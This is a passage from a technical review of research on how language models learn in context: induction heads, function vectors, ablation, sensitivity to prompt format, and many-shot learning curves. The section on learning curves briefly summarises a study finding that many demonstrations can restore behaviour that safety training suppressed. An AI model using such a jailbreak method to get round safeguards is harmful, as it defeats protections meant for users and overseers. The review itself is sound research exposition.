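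"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, the advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they never showed this increase.

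Induction heads form at the same time as the jump in in-context learning, but this is weak evidence that they cause it. Models might be learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a token's key could include part of the previous token's key. This supplies the shifted key that an induction head otherwise gets from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models made the jump, and deeper models made it earlier. The shifted key is thus enough to produce the jump, although large models may also use other mechanisms.

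In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the advantage. The ablations were less conclusive in small models with MLPs, because MLPs and attention heads can produce an effect jointly. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, and they describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational and open to confounding.

Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model could do more than copy. One of them handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the number indicated which of the four combinations it was. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination as the current one. Such examples don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

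The fall in loss also doesn't favour the circuit account over the Bayesian one. A model doing Bayesian inference would predict later tokens better too, because it would have more evidence about the kind of document it was processing.

### Inserting a task into a prompt without demonstrations

To find the heads that matter when a prompt demonstrates a task, Todd and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted one head's average at a time into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If inserting a head's average raises the probability of "short" as the opposite of "tall" from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, that head's effect is 0.06. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

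In GPT-J, most of the selected heads are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Induction heads attend in a similar way, but some of the selected heads don't attend like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table shows the resulting average accuracies, in percent, over six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten correct demonstrations.

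| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled answers | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences and, less consistently, in other prompt formats. When GPT-J continued sentences of the form "The word 'x' means", the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. With the French vector, the model continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

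The vectors contain more than a list of likely answers, although the one for capital cities does decode directly into "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched the originals only in their 100 most probable words. With these, accuracy without demonstrations fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. The effect of the original vectors also falls sharply when they are inserted at a late layer, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point have to carry out the task.

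In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave a model some demonstrations followed by a dummy question, such as "plum", and saved the entire residual stream at the final token after a chosen layer. They then ran the model on the real question alone, replacing the state at the same layer and position with the saved one. Later heads have no demonstrations to attend to in the second run, and the dummy question keeps the real answer out of the saved state.

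Across 18 tasks and seven models, Hendel and colleagues' method of replacing the state kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of normal prompting, while prompts without demonstrations reached only 10 to 20%. When Todd and colleagues added an average of the entire residual stream in GPT-J, accuracy reached only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues' result may be better because replacing the state removes the default answer forming there, and because they chose the best layer for each model.

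Hendel and colleagues also left the demonstrations in place and inserted the vector for a conflicting task. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, a vector for "-ing" forms made the model produce the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet, a vector for capitalisation made it produce a capital letter 77% of the time. So on these tasks, the later layers rely mostly on the vector even when the demonstrations are available. However, the tasks all have one-token answers, and the experiments don't show how the model forms the vector.

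### Two kinds of head and two measures

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly the head attended from each repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. The function-vector score is the head's average effect across tasks on shuffled prompts, measured with Todd and colleagues' method.

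In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and the overlap in the others was 5 to 15%. But the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the best induction heads could therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors.

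To separate the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads only if they were outside the top 2% for function vectors, and removed function-vector heads only if they were outside the top 2% for induction. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over the task prompts, which disrupts the network less than setting it to zero. They then measured accuracy with ten demonstrations in each prompt, on 19 tasks they hadn't used to score the heads.

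Without exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. With exclusion, removing them did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened as models got larger. Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from small models, so model size accounts for part of the disagreement.

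Yin and Steinhardt attribute more of the difference in results to the measure. When they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in the larger models, although this gap narrowed with model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the ablations in three further models and finds the same split between the measures. It also helps explain the split by showing that, after the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads stays roughly level through the text, while the damage from removing induction heads grows.

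The difference between the losses at two positions doesn't change when removing heads raises both losses equally. Suppose the loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. If removing some heads raises both losses by 0.2, the difference is still 0.4, although the model has become worse. If removing other heads raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and by 0.2 at the 500th, the difference falls to 0.25, even though the total damage is smaller.

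The comparison of few-shot accuracy is also somewhat uneven, because Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads for their effect on answers to demonstrated tasks, but induction heads for where they attend in random text. Testing on new tasks reduces the function-vector heads' advantage but doesn't remove it. The finding that pure induction heads matter little is less affected, because it comes from a comparison with random heads. But it doesn't show that matching and copying are unimportant, because the exclusion leaves intact any head that performs both functions, as Olsson and colleagues' more abstract heads might.

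Some tasks do seem to need induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

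Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn the more effective function-vector mechanism.

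Their alternative explanation is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, so its induction score falls as it takes on more functions. They consider this less likely, because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal. Training a model while suppressing its induction heads would test more directly whether function-vector heads depend on induction. If they do, they should form late or not at all. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must have caused the early improvement.

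*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the demonstrated labels, and found that some push the model away from the correct answer. Removing a whole group of heads therefore measures only their net effect.

### What ablation leaves open

A head may be necessary for a task without carrying any information about which task to do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four tests of a head's role:

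- whether removing the head damages the behaviour;
- whether a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation;
- whether restoring the original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage;
- whether moving the activation to a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Heads were selected by ablation. In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on clock-time problems by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The drop was at most 0.486 nats on any other type of problem. A classifier could usually identify the type of problem from the selected heads. Restoring the most important head's activation while the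 model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

When Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition problem to a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction problem. The activation was therefore not carrying an instruction to add, even though the head would have passed most tests that researchers normally use. The head is in the first layer, where it can combine only information about individual tokens, so it may supply material that later layers need.

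Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads whose activations repaired the damage in this way. None transferred the computation cleanly. The activation either had almost no effect, pushed the answer in the wrong direction or did no better than the controls. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. MLPs, or a larger group of heads than Quirke moved, might also carry a task.

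These failures don't necessarily apply to function-vector heads, which Quirke did not select for the main test. As a check on the method, he inserted a function vector into a Qwen prompt that left the task open, and the success rate on comparisons rose from 27% to 80%. Todd and colleagues' vectors also produce correct answers to new questions. They can't do this by carrying an answer across, because averaging over many prompts removes any one answer. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in most of their 12 models, function vectors restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the demonstrated answers. These insertions are the evidence that function-vector heads carry a task, since the ablations show only that the model depends on the heads.

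When Quirke's prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same function vector left the success rate at zero. Hendel and colleagues' vectors overrode conflicting demonstrations, but they replaced the entire state at the final token, whereas Quirke added a vector to that state and left the competing information in place.

### Does the vector record a degree of belief?

A function vector might be how a model represents the concept it has inferred. If so, the vector's strength should vary with the evidence in the prompt. In small models trained on known tasks, Yan and colleagues found task-vector weights close to the exact posterior, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also reports task vectors that represent the posterior. Language models are harder to test because their priors are unknown and most studies average the vector over many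 prompts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead computed a vector for each prompt, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To isolate one demonstration's contribution, they stopped the final token from attending to the other demonstrations. They approximated the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum of the single-demonstration vectors. On average, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation, and inserting it into a prompt without demonstrations reproduced most of the full vector's effect.

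A sum of contributions resembles Bayesian updating, in which independent evidence adds in log-odds. But the contributions reach the final token through attention, and each head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head divides its attention between the demonstrations and a resting position, such as the first token, which attracts nine times as much attention as each demonstration. After n demonstrations, their combined share is n / (n + 9). The table compares this share with a Bayesian learner that starts at odds of 1 to 27 and triples the odds with each demonstration.

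| Demonstrations | Bayesian probability of the task | Attention to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 81 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |

The Bayesian log-odds rise by the same amount with every demonstration, while the log-odds of the attention share rise by the same amount each time the number of demonstrations doubles. An experimenter could measure how far each prompt's vector extends in the direction of the task and see which pattern the measurements follow. The curve might not distinguish the two explanations, because Bigelow and colleagues' discounted version of Bayesian updating resembles the attention pattern when the discount is strong.

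Existing measurements reveal little about this length. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the function vectors of Llama 2 7B settled on a stable direction as the number of demonstrations rose from four to ten. It compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length. Some settling is also expected, because any average changes less as examples accumulate. Wang and colleagues scored vectors by their best accuracy over a range of multipliers, so a short vector and a long one in the same direction could receive the same score.

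Wang and colleagues' results on ambiguous demonstrations are more informative. "Put → put", for example, fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", whereas "go → went" rules out copying. In prompts for a past-tense task with three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten, the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of the attention they paid to demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues blocked information from passing between demonstrations, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that equal attention would give. In prompts with five demonstrations, however, the heads gave more attention to the unambiguous ones even without this exchange. The heads therefore attend more to informative demonstrations, which is consistent with Bayesian inference, and this preference is stronger when the model can compare demonstrations.

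That comparison also improved the vectors, which could have come from changing where the heads look or what information they bring over. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys, which determine where the heads look, from either the normal run or the run without exchange, and varied the information separately in the same way. Changing where the heads looked usually helped more, and more consistently. But in prompts without ambiguous demonstrations, the heads mostly favoured recent demonstrations, which a strict Bayesian would not do with interchangeable examples.

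In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations changed which of them the heads attended to most, while replacing the question mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations. This counts against simple lookup by similarity, in which the choice of demonstrations should depend on the question. The question affected that choice more in capitalisation tasks. False induction heads do match the question's class, so the same model may use a task vector for antonyms and lookup for arbitrary labels.

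Repeating one demonstration would test whether the vector's strength reflects belief about the task or just the number of examples. After one "hot → cold", nine more copies give a Bayesian no further reason to prefer antonyms to another fixed rule that turns "hot" into "cold". A head that gives each copy its own share of attention would still strengthen the vector. Ten different antonym pairs should strengthen it on either account, so the test should compare that prompt with the one that repeats a single pair.

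If the function vector acts as evidence, its strength should also predict what it takes to override it. Quirke's explicit request may have outweighed the vector he inserted, in which case a large enough multiple of the same vector should reverse the answer. The multiple needed should shrink as the experimenter adds informative demonstrations of the vector's task to the prompt, but not as she adds copies of a demonstration already there.

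## Changes in prompt wording and format

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's behaviour when someone edits a prompt in a way that leaves the task the same. The edit might replace a separator, change the capitals, ask for a letter instead of a word, or paraphrase the instruction. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, give an extreme case. The task is to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they concern: gender, profession, race or religion. Below the instruction, a prompt with one demonstration might look like this (the passages here are invented):

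```
passage:The librarian hardly ever spoke.
 answer:profession
passage:The plumber arrived two hours late.
 answer:
```

The other format leaves out the colons:

```
passage The librarian hardly ever spoke.
 answer profession
passage The plumber arrived two hours late.
 answer
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so with the colons the model probably gave most passages a label that was rarely right.

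### How much formatting changes accuracy

Sclar and colleagues sampled formats systematically by writing a grammar that treats a format as a set of choices: the separator after a field name such as "passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalisation, and the option numbering. They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. The spread for a task is the accuracy of its best format minus that of its worst.

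The median spread across ten formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76. Ten is a small sample, and testing more formats can widen the spread but not narrow it. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a median spread of 17.1 points. The effect persisted with larger models, with instruction tuning, and with five demonstrations instead of one.

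The format that worked better with one model also often worked worse with another. When one of two formats did better with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it also did better with the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these reversals must be noise from pairs of formats that hardly differed.

Later models are still sensitive to some changes in prompt format, but not all. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator between demonstrations, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.7% with "&" and 52.0% with a line break. The 70-billion-parameter version varied almost as much, from 64.2% to 80.2%. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3% over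 all the separators, so the question mark was unusually bad.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of edit to prompts without demonstrations, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost with the most damaging edit of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words or spacing | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
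|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The padding consisted of five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The typo setting is much harsher, since it can alter about half of the words, which may simply make the question harder to read. Paraphrasing did little damage except to GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may even make a question easier by standardising its wording.

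### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A benchmark has to score a model's output as right or wrong. One method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. Another searches the generated text for the expected answer, which may require the model to write its answer in a rigid form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A format can therefore lower a model's score without making the model worse at the task.

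Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates for each task. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they compared the probabilities of the options. When they let the model write its answer and used another language model to judge it, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

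This comparison changes more than the scoring, because writing out an answer is a somewhat different task from only ranking the options. The averages also don't show changes in individual answers, since templates that make some answers wrong and correct others can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. In a check by human annotators, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on a set of difficult science questions only 52% did.

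*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about scoring. In 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models, differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the output.

The scoring method can even reverse the result that opened this section. When Sclar and colleagues ranked the four possible answers by probability, accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. When they checked whether the generated text started with the right answer, it was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them. Spacing might be responsible, since the text check ignored it, while a ranking depends on the exact tokens it compares. Neither the Bayesian nor the circuit account should have to explain an effect that reverses with the scoring method.

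But some sensitivity remains on tasks that have no correct answer to extract. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the structural novelty of models' answers to an open-ended prompt. Across six wordings of the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. One rewording raised the scores of both models, and of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4 and two others. This agreement suggests that the rewording slightly changed the meaning of the request, rather than triggering a separate quirk in each network.

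Other behaviour hardly changes when prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 scenarios in which a model has to choose what to attend to first, and found no statistically reliable change in how often four current models put a living subject first.

### Format as evidence about the document

In the Bayesian account, a format is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, and so about what answer to expect. Numbered questions with lettered options probably come from an exam, whereas the same questions joined by ampersands could come from almost any kind of document. This account predicts that format should matter less as the demonstrations make the task clear, and that models should do worse with rare formats than with common ones.

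Suppose the odds of the demonstrated task, before any demonstrations, are 1 to 4 with a familiar format and 1 to 100 with an unusual one. If each demonstration multiplies the odds by five, the probability of the task changes as follows.

| Demonstrations | Familiar format | Unusual format | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
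| 3 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The unusual format is always two demonstrations behind the usual one. The difference between the formats grows at first, so greater sensitivity to format with one or two demonstrations than with none would still be consistent with the account. But by five demonstrations, the difference has almost disappeared.

The data don't show this fading. Sclar and colleagues found that, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one demonstration and at least 31 with five. Su and colleagues had models sort bank customers' questions into categories labelled with arbitrary codes. Llama 3.1 8B could score about 20% or about 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations, and large gaps persisted from two demonstrations to ten. Ten demonstrations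 may still be too few if each provides little evidence.

The prediction also assumes that the format counts as evidence only once, but a separator appears again with every demonstration. Without Xie and colleagues' assumption that delimiters carry little information about the concept, misleading evidence can accumulate as fast as useful evidence, and the format's effect need not fade. A Bayesian account can explain the persistent gaps this way, but only by giving up the prediction that the effect fades.

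The evidence on rare formats is mixed. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) found that prompts with lower perplexity, meaning the model predicts their text better, gave better results over a wide range of tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a related finding, that instruction-tuned models do consistently worse on valid instructions phrased in ways they haven't seen. Familiarity alone may not be enough to predict performance, and *FamiCom* (2024) adds a measure of prompt complexity.

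The effects of separators are harder to explain by how common each symbol is. The line break, surely the most common way to separate examples, did well across the models that Su and colleagues tested, but so did "!", which hardly anyone uses for this purpose. The worst choices were "&" for Llama 3.1 8B and "#" for Qwen2.5 7B, although both symbols are common in lists and headings. A symbol's overall frequency might matter less than how often it separates exam questions, but checking this would require counting those uses in the training text.

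The disagreement between the two sizes of Llama 2 is harder to explain by how rare a format is, because both models learned from the same text. If a format's frequency in that text determined how well it worked, the two models should have agreed far more often than 57% of the time. Lu and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement between models on the order of demonstrations.

Another result favours the Bayesian account. In Su and colleagues' experiments, adding a line that named the separator raised accuracy, averaged over all the separators, by 1.5 to 27.9 points. One would expect this if the models had been uncertain about how to divide up the prompt.

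### Function vectors from different formats

A circuit explanation has to show which components a format change affects. Su and colleagues took a step towards this with a task in which the model looks up a key in a list and returns the matching value. Replacing the spaces between entries with line breaks increased the importance of the right key, relative to the other keys, by 25% in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe this as a change in attention, but their method, feature ablation, measures how much a part of the input matters to the output, so it doesn't identify the attention heads involved.

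Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, examined the heads directly in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They used seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts. An open-ended prompt might pair "hairy" with "bald", while a multiple-choice prompt lists four words and the answer is a letter in brackets.

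They chose the function-vector heads by their average effect across all the formats and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. But for each relation, such as opposites, the vector from open-ended prompts was almost at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts.

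Three heads were among the ten most effective in every format, but their outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The difference between formats therefore isn't due to each one relying on entirely separate heads. It also isn't due to multiple-choice prompts asking for letters, since their vectors stayed apart from the open-ended ones when the answers were words.

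Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation but not on the format. For every head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs on each pair of prompts. They measured how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that showed the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

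Concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation, though prompts of the same question type still had an average similarity of 0.55. The concept vectors came from different heads than the function vectors, but in similar layers. In all four models, the top five heads for the two kinds of vector did not overlap, and the top 20 had at most four heads in common.

To test how well the vectors transfer, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed examples of a relation with English-to-French translations, so that the model would normally translate the final word. They then added a vector for the relation. Before they added a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation of "salty" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after they added a vector for opposites.

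| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (as in *sucré*), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors usually had a stronger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but concept vectors worked more consistently when the formats differed. When the test used Spanish words, concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model produce the opposite in Spanish, so it seems that these vectors strengthen the relation and the prompt determines the language.

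The function vectors' behaviour makes sense if they specify the next output. *Sucré* is a correct opposite in French, and a multiple-choice answer starts with a bracket. The multiple-choice vector seems to encode something like "opposites, answered as a bracketed letter" rather than the relation alone. A Bayesian latent concept could include the same details, because a multiple-choice exam and a list of word pairs are different kinds of document. But the result undermines the simpler idea that a prompt sets one format-independent task vector, whose strength could measure the model's belief in the task.

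Concept vectors come closer to that idea, but there is less evidence that the model uses them. They had little effect on prompts without demonstrations, and inserting single heads' outputs into other prompts never identified the concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that those heads may detect a relation that the function-vector heads then apply, or may form a backup circuit.

The format dependence is also only partial. When Opiełka and colleagues took a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into open-ended English prompts with disrupted demonstrations, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. Steering used the summed output of five heads multiplied by ten, which may have made the bracket more prominent than it is when the model runs normally.

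### Predicting which edits matter

The Bayesian account predicted that format would matter and that unfamiliar wording would tend to do worse. At least if the format counts only once, it also wrongly predicted that the effect of format would fade over the range that researchers have tested. The circuit account predicted less in advance. Todd and colleagues had already found that function vectors worked less consistently in other prompt formats, but that doesn't imply that vectors for the same task in different formats would be nearly orthogonal. Now that researchers have found that they are, the circuit account predicts poor transfer between formats that require different kinds of output.

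Neither account predicted which small edits would matter. The Bayesian formula cannot predict the effect of the colons in the stereotype task without a measurement of how common each format is, and the function-vector experiments compare much larger changes. One could take function vectors from the prompts with and without colons and insert each into the other prompt. If the colons weaken the vector, inserting the vector from the more accurate format should restore the lost accuracy. If accuracy stays low, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the model turns the task into an answer.

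In a simple form of the Bayesian account, each formatting choice adds its own independent evidence, so two changes to different parts of a format should push accuracy in the same direction about half the time. Sclar and colleagues made two successive changes to many formats and found that accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only 32 to 34% of cases. Three accuracies in random order would do so 33% of the time. They measured each accuracy on only 250 examples, and some pairs of changes may have affected the same part of the format, both of which would move the figure towards a third. Still, the result gives no evidence that adding up the effects of a format's parts predicts its overall effect.

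The model's internal state is somewhat more informative. A classifier using the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could identify with at least 98% accuracy which of ten formats a prompt used. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart using only two summary dimensions tended to have a larger spread, with a correlation of 0.42 with one demonstration and 0.56 with five. This correlation helps identify sensitive tasks, but it doesn't show which of two formats is better. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) defined a similar task, predicting from the wording whether a slightly altered prompt will still get a correct answer. The task was difficult for the methods tested, which included asking language models.

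## Learning curves over hundreds of examples

A many-shot learning curve plots the probability of the demonstrated behaviour against the number of demonstrations, which can run into the hundreds. Most of the experiments on labels and tasks stopped at forty demonstrations or fewer, often while the model's answers were still changing. A longer curve shows how quickly that probability rises and where it levels off, so predicting the whole curve is a harder test for an explanation than predicting that a switch will occur.

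Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that enough demonstrations can bring back behaviour that safety training has suppressed. They measure the loss on the demonstrated behaviour and report that it follows a power law:

loss = C · n^(−α) + L,

where n is the number of demonstrations, L is the floor that the loss approaches, C sets the height of the curve above the floor, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations halve the distance to the floor. When L is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

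The same kind of curve appeared on ordinary tasks, such as commonsense questions and trivia. On many tasks, larger models had larger exponents. This fits the suggestion, made earlier about flipped labels, that larger models get more evidence from each demonstration. But on two benchmarks, one testing truthfulness and the other school mathematics, a formula with a single exponent for all model sizes fitted well.

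A power law gives an infinite loss when there are no demonstrations, so it can't describe the start of the curve. Anil and colleagues therefore also propose a bounded version, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + L, which starts at a finite value and begins to fall noticeably when n is around n_c. They chose both formulas mainly because the formulas fit the data.

### A curve derived from repeated updating

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a curve from Bayes' rule instead. In the simplest case there are two tasks, the demonstrated one with prior ρ₊ and an alternative with prior ρ₋. Each demonstration has probability P₊ under the demonstrated task and P₋ under the alternative. Each demonstration multiplies a task's weight by that probability, so after n demonstrations the weights are ρ₊P₊ⁿ and ρ₋P₋ⁿ. Averaging P₊ and P₋ with these weights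 gives the prediction for the next example:

probability = (ρ₊P₊^(n+1) + ρ₋P₋^(n+1)) / (ρ₊P₊ⁿ + ρ₋P₋ⁿ).

The swapped film labels in the opening example follow this formula, with a prior of 0.01 for swapped labelling, P₊ = 0.9 and P₋ = 0.3. After four demonstrations, the formula gives the probability of 0.57 shown in the last column of that table. As n grows, the probability levels off at P₊, which may be well below 1.

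The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical and each one as a single update. Real demonstrations contain several tokens and vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues replace n in the exponents with Kn, where K is an efficiency coefficient. If K is 0.1, the film example would need forty demonstrations to reach 0.57. K scales the evidence from every demonstration by the same factor, so total evidence still grows linearly with the number of demonstrations. In Bigelow and colleagues' model, each further demonstration adds less evidence than the one before.

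Arora and colleagues compare this law with the two power laws and with a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, which is nearly the same as the bounded power law. The last column of the table gives the number of parameters each law needs to describe five tasks.

| Law | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power | loss = C · n^(−α) + L | 15 |
| Bounded power | loss = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + L | 20 |
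| Logistic | loss = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + L | 20 |
| Bayesian | the formula above, with Kn for n | 16 |

A full Bayesian law for five tasks would need 31 parameters, because every task gives its own probability to examples from every other task. Arora and colleagues reduce the number to 16 by assuming that many of these probabilities are equal.

The laws differ most late in the learning curve. Under the Bayesian law, once the demonstrated task has most of the posterior probability, a fixed number of further demonstrations halves the remaining gap between performance and its limit. Under a power law, halving that gap takes a fixed multiple of the demonstrations already given, so each halving takes more demonstrations than the last.

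### Which law fits best

Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five equally common concepts. They measured each law's error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability. All four laws fitted complete curves about equally well, with errors of 0.027 to 0.028. To test extrapolation, they fitted each law to the beginning of a curve and measured its error on the rest. The table averages their results over five model sizes.

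| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

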